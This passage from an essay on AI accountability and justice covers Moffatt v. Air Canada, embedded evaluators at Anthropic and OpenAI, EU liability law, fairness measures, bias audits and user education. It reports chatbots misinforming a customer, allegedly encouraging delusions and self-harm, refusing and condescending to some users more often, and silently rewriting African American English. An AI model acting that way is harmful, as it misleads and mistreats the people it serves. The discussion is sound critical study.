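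Other philosophers Johnson discusses dispute the premise about control. Santoro and colleagues observe that societies already hold people responsible for outcomes they could not control. Under strict liability, for example, a company must pay for certain kinds of harm even if nobody shows it did anything wrong. Nagenborg and colleagues argue that answering for risky products is part of being an engineer, whether or not the engineer can control them.

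Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, accepting that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without adequate warning of the dangers. This concession seems crucial. The manufacturer decided to sell a lift that could cause a half-hour delay, even though it did not control the delay itself. A developer similarly decides what to test, which uses to allow and when to release its model, even though it cannot foresee each sentence the model will write. Matthias answers that there may have been no safer lift to sell. This might excuse the manufacturer from blame if the lift is worth having, but it does not explain why the unlucky passenger should bear the loss.

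Strict liability lets victims be compensated without deciding who is to blame. Cooper and colleagues favour it for many harms to which many people contributed, because it moves the "bad luck" from victims to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, which gives that party a reason to take extraordinary care. But a company that must pay for every bad outcome may withdraw a service that helps far more people than it hurts. There may also be rare cases in which a developer took every reasonable precaution and nobody deserves blame. Matthias is right about those cases, but they are no different in kind from accidents with older machines, for which taxpayers and insurers have long shared the cost. Nearly twenty years after his article, Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, which suggests that he too had come to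 see it as partly a matter of power.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, became well known because the airline tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date.

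This was wrong. The chatbot's answer linked to a page on the same website, which said that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt also phoned the airline and learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about late applications. Relying on the chatbot, Moffatt bought two tickets for a little over $1,600 in total and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. In February 2023, after months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay.

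Air Canada ran the chatbot and Moffatt relied on it, but the decision does not identify who built it. The airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system it was. It may well not have been a modern language model, since the conversation was almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The case is still relevant here because its reasoning does not depend on how the chatbot produced its words.

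The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this amounted to saying that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording is his, though news reports often attribute the idea to Air Canada. The airline also said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site, and it relied on terms in its contract with passengers.

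Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had acted negligently in making it, that relying on it was reasonable, and that the reliance caused a loss. The airline owed that duty because Moffatt was its customer. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It could not explain why customers should trust one part of its site more than another or check each part against the rest. Air Canada's argument from the contract failed because it never produced the relevant terms. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

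This was accountability in Bovens's full sense, though the sum was small. It also removed two of Nissenbaum's barriers. The airline could not blame the computer, and the problem of many hands did not matter because Rivers held the company as a whole to account. If a contractor had supplied a faulty chatbot, Air Canada could have pursued the contractor separately, without making Moffatt wait.

The case was easy to decide, however, because Moffatt had a screenshot, the airline's own website contradicted the chatbot, and the financial loss was simple to calculate. A person whose health suffers after months of conversations with a general assistant may have none of these advantages. The decision also leaves ownership without liability largely intact, since a better-prepared company might have produced a contract that excluded the claim. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the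 lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes this one as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision holds a deployer liable to its own customer and does not settle what the developer of a model owes to anyone.

### Who can look inside, and who can impose consequences

A developer's own staff can examine a model before it harms anyone. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed an internal audit in five stages. Auditors set the scope, map the people and teams involved, collect the documents, test the system and then weigh the risks before the company decides whether to release it. They can see training data and unreleased models that a company would seldom show outsiders. But they work for the same company as the people whose work they check, and managers can overrule them or keep their report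 private.

Such a process would at least make a team ask questions it might otherwise skip. None of the three Finnish health projects had discussed how its system might affect patients and others, even though one was building a tool to help diagnose illness. The developers had ethical worries but did little about them, partly because, as one put it, "It is just a prototype." However, customers were already trying these prototypes in practice. Three small projects cannot represent a whole industry.

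In 2026 some developers began to let outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, was getting much the same access as Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious people or competitors. Outsiders would therefore see the evidence and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

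*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they still cannot check the reasoning, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

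In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before Anthropic announced the details, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is weak on the most important point, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

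But Gyges goes too far in treating the arrangement as no check at all, because outside criticism can change what a company says about its risks. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it expected the company to revise the public version in line with the changes the review discussed, and promised to publish a further review if the revisions affected its opinions. Under Bovens's definition, the prospect of public criticism is a consequence, though a mild one, and it is weakest when the evidence for the criticism is confidential.

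OpenAI made similar arrangements a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR now assesses both companies, which should help it compare them but also means that much depends on one small organisation.

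| Forum | What it can see | Independence from the developer | Consequences it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Potentially everything, including unreleased models | Low: the developer employs them | Recommendations that managers can reject |
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Partial: a separate body, present by invitation | Published criticism, subject to redaction |
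| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | Partial: separate bodies, present by agreement | Published criticism, subject to redaction and requests for delay |
| Courts | Evidence that the parties produce, under court order if necessary | High: public authority | Compensation, penalties and orders to change conduct |

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies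 for the whole industry. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits.

The states still have to prove these allegations. They are partly about what OpenAI told the public, and the responsibility gap gives the company little defense there. Nobody can fully explain why ChatGPT produced a particular sentence, but people at OpenAI wrote the company's safety claims and can explain what they knew at the time. Claims about injuries to particular people are harder to prove, because lawyers have to connect a conversation to what somebody did afterwards. Court cases are also slow, and if the parties settle, the public may never see the evidence.

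### Liability without proof of fault

In 2024 the EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which moves closer to the strict liability that Cooper and colleagues want. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

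An ordinary claimant would often be unable to prove that a language model is defective, so the directive also helps with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. Judges must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release, so the maker of Matthias's lift could no longer escape liability simply by saying that the lift had changed its own settings. The manufacturer may still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of models that nobody fully understands will probably use this defence where they can, although member states can restrict it.

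The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a European customer in Moffatt's position would have had to rely on other law. It also does not cover discrimination or breaches of privacy in themselves. According to its recitals, the explanatory passages at the start, information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the contents of things like e-books. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is only information, while the injured person's lawyer would reply that the defect is in the software that produced it. Courts will have to choose between these readings, and their choice will determine how much protection the directive adds for people harmed by what a chatbot tells them.

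## What does justice require of a language model?

The use of a language model can be unjust if it distributes benefits unfairly, leaves people no way to challenge a decision, or treats some groups with less respect than others. Philosophers disagree about what a fair share is, and statistics cannot settle the question because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Researchers can still test how a model behaves in a particular use. Recent tests have found biases in opposite directions, depending on the model and the task.

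### Shares, procedures and recognition

Distributive justice concerns who gets what. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) applies it whenever a model allocates opportunities or resources, as when a recruiter asks a chatbot to pick ten of 200 applicants for interview. A model that answers medical questions well in English and badly in Telugu also distributes a benefit unequally, even though nobody decided anything about any individual Telugu speaker.

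Procedural justice concerns how decisions are made and whether the people they affect can contest them. Thomas (2023), in *AI and Power*, describes Tammy Dobbs, one of many Americans who lost care when a faulty algorithm cut the benefits of people with cerebral palsy. When Dobbs, who needed help to get out of bed, asked for an explanation, officials told her only that the algorithm had determined the result. The error came to light through a long court case. Thomas argues that Dobbs needed a way to get the decision changed more than she needed an explanation. The algorithm was not a language model, but a benefits office that used a language model to assess claims could wrong people in the same way.

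Equal recognition means treating people as equals whose identity and way of life deserve respect. Suppose a woman writes a message in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and asks a model to shorten it. The model also rewrites it in standard English without telling her. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) audits this behavior. It denies her equal recognition because it treats her dialect as a mistake, even though she loses no money or job. *Just AI Governance* takes the idea of recognition from the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who adds representation, which concerns who has a say in the decisions.

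### Gabriel's account

The Belmont commissioners listed several ways to define a just share but did not choose among them. Gabriel (2022), a research scientist at DeepMind, chooses one in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, building on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what principles people would pick for their society if they did not know what position they would hold in it. He thought the result would be fair because nobody could tailor the principles to their own advantage. He applied these principles to the "basic structure" of society, meaning the major institutions that assign rights and shape people's prospects, and left people relatively free elsewhere.

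Gabriel argues that AI has become part of society's basic structure where it helps to decide who gets bail, welfare, a loan or a job. In these roles it profoundly affects people's lives, and it also affects whether inequalities build up until some people are too badly off to refuse whatever terms the powerful offer them.

Rawls's publicity condition requires reasons that people with different values could accept, so a company cannot justify a language model merely by saying that it is profitable. Developers and deployers must also test the model before deployment and explain its performance in ordinary language. The model must respect basic liberties, which rules out applying a public institution's rules unevenly because of racial bias. Gabriel thinks these liberties may now include protection from invasive surveillance and manipulation.

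The other two demands go further. Fair equality of opportunity means that people of similar ability should have roughly equal prospects, whatever their race, sex or class. Ignoring these characteristics when making a decision is not enough if earlier disadvantages still determine who succeeds. The difference principle allows inequalities only if they do as much as possible for the worst-off. Suppose a welfare office is choosing between two chat assistants. One saves most claimants two hours but gives no help to those who read poorly, while the other saves everybody one hour. The principle favours the second, even if the first saves more time in total.

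This account fits a model used to rank job applicants much better than one used to write a birthday poem. Gabriel is unsure how far the principles extend. He thinks search and recommendation tools probably affect people profoundly enough to qualify, but he is less sure that they affect the build-up of inequality. The same language model can rank applicants and write poems, so its developer cannot settle whether the stricter demands apply, because that depends on the use, which deployers often choose.

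*Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) raises two criticisms of Rawls that also apply to Gabriel. The first is that principles for a whole society's institutions give little guidance on how one person or firm should behave. The second is that Rawls designed his principles for an ideal society, not for present conditions. Gabriel partly answers the first by arguing that everyone has a duty to support just institutions, and that for the makers of new technology this becomes a duty not to deploy products that subvert them. He also admits that his demands may conflict, because treating individuals consistently can produce different outcomes for different groups.

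### What a bias test leaves out

Some critics think tests for bias distract from larger injustices. Thomas discusses a study of commercial face-analysis software in which IBM's product was 99.7% accurate for light-skinned men and 65% accurate for dark-skinned women. Training the software on more photographs of dark-skinned women might have narrowed that gap. But police in several American cities used facial recognition to identify Black people protesting against police racism, and greater accuracy would have made this easier. Thomas quotes the researcher Timnit Gebru, who wants people to ask whether a task should exist, who owns the data and who will use the system on whom. Another researcher, Pratyusha Kalluri, recommends asking how an AI application shifts power.

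A test showing that a writing assistant serves women and men equally well would not show whether the novelists whose books went into the training data received anything, how much the developer paid the workers who rated its answers, or whether a handful of companies should control such a widely used tool. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot how coffee beans are roasted. Fairness to websites is usually measured by whether a search engine gives each a reasonable share of visitors, but that measure cannot be applied if the chatbot answers from their content without sending anyone to them.

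The critics are right that a model can pass every bias test and still be part of an unjust arrangement. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) similarly draws on Rawls to argue that a statistically fair system can still be unjust if it violates basic liberties. But someone who is denied an interview because of her name has a complaint no matter who owns the model, and a bias test may be the only way to show that her complaint is justified. Knowing who gains power also doesn't tell us how much power anyone should have.

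Gabriel's account covers some of what the critics want. The difference principle applies to wealth and social standing, and he argues that taxing the winners afterwards is not enough if a different system would have created less inequality. He also defends the public's right to influence technologies with very large effects, but he says much less about who should own them.

### Why measures of fairness clash

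Statistical fairness compares a system's results for different groups. The best-known dispute about it concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

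Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true and that the first largely followed from the second. Her argument uses four quantities, each calculated separately for each group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend.
- *FPR*, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the program nevertheless rates high-risk.
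- *FNR*, the false-negative rate, is the share of people who do reoffend whom the program rates low-risk.

These quantities always satisfy the equation

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people both have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, but half of group A reoffend, compared with a fifth of group B.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
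| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, rated high-risk (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone rated high-risk, if 80% of them reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high-risk but do not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

High-risk ratings are equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be rated high-risk as those in group B. Equalising these false-positive rates would make either the positive predictive value (PPV) or the false-negative rate (FNR) unequal. The conflict disappears only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the program never wrongly rates anyone high-risk.

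In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false-negative rate were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white defendants, which widened the gap.

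The equation does not determine which measure to give up. A judge who wants a rating to mean the same thing for everyone has reason to want equal PPVs, while people who will not reoffend have reason to want equal false-positive rates, which give them the same protection from harsher treatment. The concerns also differ depending on whether a high-risk rating leads to extra support or a longer sentence. The base rates may be misleading too, because the records can only include reoffending that came to official attention, which depends partly on where police look. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

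### Why the measures do not carry over to a chatbot

COMPAS predicts one thing, whether a defendant will reoffend, and someone can later check whether it was right. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, points out that the usual measures of fairness between groups need clear categories, which a language model's output often lacks. If a model writes a letter of condolence, for example, there is no prediction to check and so no way to calculate a false-positive rate.

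Anthis and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can make a general-purpose model fair in the sense these measures require. One simple approach to fairness is to hide sensitive information from the system, as a bank might delete the "sex" column from its loan data. This is impossible for a language model because such information appears throughout ordinary writing. In their example, Alice's Portuguese upbringing makes her trip to South America easier. If "Portugal" were deleted from the story, the reader couldn't understand why. Models can also guess an author's age, sex and location from text that never mentions them.

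Fairness also requires different things in different uses. Sex should not affect a loan decision, but it may be essential to medical advice, so removing all information about sex from a model would make its medical advice worse. A model would have to meet different standards for very many combinations of task, population and characteristic. Models that each pass a fairness test could still be unfair together, for example when an employer uses one to summarise CVs and another to rank the summaries.

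The word "impossible" in the title of Anthis and colleagues' paper is a little strong, since they concede that they did not develop the argument mathematically and that someone may invent a better framework. They do show that a developer cannot honestly certify a general-purpose model as fair for everything. But once an employer uses the model to screen applicants for one job, the older measures partly apply again, as does Chouldechova's equation. The employer can see how well its hires perform, though it usually never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

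Anthis and colleagues therefore want tests for particular uses, based on the harms that could occur in each. Developers would share information about how people use their models, and affected people would help design the tests. AI could run these tests on a larger scale, but it might miss biases that it shares with the models it tests.

Researchers often change only a name or dialect in a prompt and compare the model's answers. This test requires no data on what later happened to anyone, but it is narrow. Real people from different groups differ in more than their names, and a model that passes the test has not met every reasonable standard of fairness.

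### When only the dialect changes

Hofmann and colleagues ran the best-known dialect test in their 2024 paper, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave models texts in African American English and standard American English and asked what the writers were like. Haq and Saldías (2026) recount in *Dialect vs Demographics* that the models described African Americans comparatively favourably when a prompt named their race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect suggested their race. The contrast was especially large in models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-4. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

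Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, repeated the idea with the later models Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version that human workers had written to match its meaning. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, laziness and politeness. Overall, they rated the tweets in African American English worse, and the difference grew when a model saw both versions together.

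This matters for hiring, because recruiters usually compare candidates. A company that tested its model on one applicant at a time could underestimate the bias that would appear in a shortlist. Naming the dialect in the prompt increased the bias, which seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues. The results may differ because the earlier prompts named a race and the later ones a dialect. Kondapally and colleagues also trained models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap on some traits when the models received the tweets separately, but did not work consistently for comparisons.

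### When only the name changes

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models in the role of a hiring manager. It used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and pairs of fictional applicants who differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically White. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a telephone interview.

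GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. This gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points that Gao and colleagues cite from an experiment with American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results could be due to chance. The other four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

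Gao and colleagues think that later training first overcorrected the original bias and then moved closer to neutrality. They did not test the cause, but their explanation is plausible, particularly since GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no clear gap on race or sex. They consider a preference in either direction unfair. Someone who accepts Gabriel's view might favour measures that correct for past disadvantage, but would want a public justification for them, which a three-point preference lacks if the employer does not know about it.

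In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. They had five models, most of them fairly old, estimate a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In both roles, every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

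These versions differed in how they described the applicant, as well as in the name. A male applicant might be "decisive" and a female one "empathetic", because Keita and colleagues wanted to imitate how people often describe men and women. In a smaller test of 300 CVs and four models, they gave both versions the same descriptions. The male name, title and pronouns alone still raised the estimate in three models for the ordinary recruiter, but in only one for the senior expert. Where this effect was clear, it explained roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions explained the rest. An employer that only hid applicants' names would therefore leave much of the difference in place.

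The prompt can also change the result. According to Keita and colleagues, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working when the prompt included realistic details about the job. The gaps reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. None of these experiments measures what employers do with a model's advice, and most of the models are cheaper or older than the strongest ones now available. The results still give employers good reason to test the exact model, prompt and task they intend to use. Biased screening also carries legal risk. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

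### Quality and cost across users and languages

A model can also be unfair to its users by giving some of them worse answers. Haq and Saldías describe an earlier experiment in which researchers put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B were all less accurate when the biography suggested poor English, little education or an origin outside the United States. The models also refused more often and were more likely to sound condescending. These users may have had less chance to learn how to spot a bad answer.

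Some of the inequality begins with the training data. Haq and Saldías cite research that found African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, partly because filters meant to remove poor or offensive writing disproportionately remove text in this dialect.

Speakers of less common languages face a similar problem. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report, GPT-4 scored 85.5% on a test of general knowledge in English and 62.0% on a translation into Telugu, a language with tens of millions of speakers. Using a model can also cost more in some languages, because developers usually charge business customers by the token, a piece of text that the model processes, and the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it published an example greeting that had previously taken 27 tokens in English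 and 159 in Telugu, and that took 24 and 45 with its new method. Telugu went from needing almost six times as many tokens as English to about twice as many, so a developer can reduce this kind of inequality considerably by redesigning its software.

Hedfeld argues that competition discourages such work, because developers earn more by serving languages with many paying customers. Under the difference principle, a small market would not excuse serving a language poorly if its speakers needed the model to reach an essential public service.

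### Political neutrality as fairness

Some people think fairness requires equal treatment of political views as well as of races and sexes. By that standard, a model treats citizens unequally if it writes a persuasive essay for one party and lectures supporters of the other. The concern is reasonable because AI-written messages can change people's views on policy. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order treated "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an ideology that could distort a model's answers.

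Opponents reply that nobody can define neutrality without making political judgements. Someone has to decide which questions are open to reasonable disagreement, and giving both sides equal space can mislead people when the evidence strongly favours one. A government that decides what counts as neutral also gains influence over models' output. Some of what people call ideology may also be an attempt to correct an existing bias.

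In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated racially diverse images of historical European and American figures who had almost all been white men. Critics saw a political agenda overriding historical accuracy. Showing a range of people makes more sense when somebody asks for a picture of a typical doctor, where it could correct a stereotype rather than falsify history. Anthis and colleagues note that outsiders could not see how the system had produced the images, which made the argument harder to resolve.

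Developers have begun to measure political bias themselves. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested its models on about 500 questions covering 100 topics, some neutral and others politically loaded. It looked for answers that expressed a political opinion as the model's own, covered one side more fully, or dismissed or inflamed the user's view, among other faults. It reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias. The second figure is low partly because most people's questions have nothing to do with politics.

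Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests for the same kind of help from opposing political positions. It rated 94% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's pairs even-handed, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic used its own model as the main grader, though it checked the results with others. Such tests are good at detecting when a model helps one side and refuses the other, but they cannot show whether both sides deserved equally sympathetic treatment on a particular question, which is what the two camps disagree about.

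### Sensitive data and Article 4a

Researchers can test a hiring system with invented names, but an employer that wants to know whether its system wrongly rejects more disabled applicants has to know which applicants are disabled. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and political opinions. A company that avoids collecting this information to protect people's privacy may therefore be unable to discover that it is discriminating against them.

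The EU addressed this problem in Article 4a of the AI Act, added by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to find and correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that deploy those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, including general-purpose language models. Using the data must be strictly necessary, and for the newly included organisations, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

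Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the six further conditions, all of which the organisation must meet:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Strict, documented controls give access only to authorised people who have a duty of confidentiality.
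- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The first condition means a company should test with invented applicants before it uses real people's ethnicity or health records. The ban on sharing protects privacy, but it may also make it harder for an independent auditor to check the company's findings. The EU's data protection authorities asked for strict limits when they reviewed the proposal in January 2026, the National Law Review reports.

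For most systems, Article 4a permits this testing but explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems, including those for recruitment, must detect, prevent and mitigate bias under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, but Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* explains that the 2026 amendments delayed the rules for these systems. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can therefore decide not to run these tests, and its voluntary commitments are unlikely to require them, since such commitments contain little about justice.

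## Does educating users protect them?

Education protects users only if it helps them tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Warnings and short lessons often just make people trust the model less, which can leave them with more wrong answers than before. Some lessons have had better results, but researchers usually test people within minutes or days of teaching them. European law requires firms to support AI literacy among their own staff, but not among the public.

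### What AI literacy means

Texas Wesleyan University's *AI Literacy* quotes a 2020 definition by the researchers Duri Long and Brian Magerko, who describe AI literacy as a set of competencies for evaluating AI critically, communicating and collaborating with it effectively, and using it as a tool online, at home and at work. Article 3(56) of the EU's AI Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow providers, deployers and affected persons to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause.

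Long and Magerko's definition of AI literacy fits someone at home asking a chatbot about a rash better than the EU AI Act's definition does. The Act's definition covers this user only as an affected person, because the term "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use. The Act's training duty does not cover this user at all.

A developer or deployer can educate users with warnings, courses or help built into the product. A warning is a short notice, such as "AI can make mistakes" beneath a chat window. It reaches every user and costs almost nothing, but it doesn't show which answers are mistaken. A course can range from a few minutes' reading to months of lessons, and reaches only the people who take it. Built-in help appears while someone is using the model, for example when an assistant indicates how uncertain it is or links to a source.

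### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong answers is called over-reliance, and rejecting right ones is called under-reliance.

Suppose a model answers 80 of a user's 100 questions correctly, and she would get 60% right on her own. If she accepts every answer, she ends up with 80 correct. If a warning makes her nervous, she might reject 30 answers at random and work those out herself. She would then discard about 24 right answers and six wrong ones, and her total would fall to 74. After a good lesson, she might instead reject 12 of the 20 wrong answers and only four of the 80 right ones, which would raise her total to about 86.

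| What the user does | Correct answers she accepts | Correct answers she works out herself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 100 answers | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects 30 at random | 56 | 18 (60% of 30) | 74 |
| Rejects 12 wrong answers and 4 right ones | 76 | 9.6 (60% of 16) | about 86 |

Each wrong answer she rejects gains her 0.6 of a correct answer on average, and each right answer she rejects loses her 0.4. Rejecting answers therefore helps only if more than two in five of those she rejects are wrong. One in five are wrong when she picks at random, and three in four are wrong after the lesson. Education has to make her better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and lowering her trust does not do that by itself.

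General distrust also does more harm as models improve. If the model were right 95 times out of 100, rejecting 30 answers at random would leave her with 10.5 fewer correct answers on average, instead of six fewer.

The example assumes that she does equally well on every question, but the questions the model gets wrong may be hard for her too. If she could answer only a quarter of the 16 rejected questions, she would gain nothing from the lesson. The example also counts all mistakes equally, although a wrong answer about a drug dose can matter far more than 20 wrong answers about films. Someone might sensibly reject many right answers to avoid a single dangerous mistake.

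Under-reliance is a problem in practice too. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed students' conversations with ChatGPT as they worked on quiz problems. In 46 of about 315 attempts, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly, while in only 13 they answered wrongly by following an incorrect and irrelevant suggestion. These counts depend partly on how often ChatGPT was right, since fewer wrong suggestions would give students fewer chances to follow one.

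### Warnings lower trust

The psychologists Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tested whether urging people to be sceptical helps. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from their German research project TRR 318, describes two experiments in which participants classified images with advice from an AI system. The advice got worse during the experiment. Calls for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to worsen it. Classifying geometric shapes is very different from using a chatbot, but the result is what one would expect when a warning gives people no way to pick out the bad advice.

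*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed warnings about using chatbots for health information. 500 American adults were randomly divided into five groups. One group saw only the usual "AI can make mistakes" line. The other four first worked through cards that each described a risk, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it. The cards covered either general or health-specific risks, and two groups also learned how language models work and why this leads to errors. Everyone then read the same five chatbot conversations, on subjects ranging from diabetes to loneliness.

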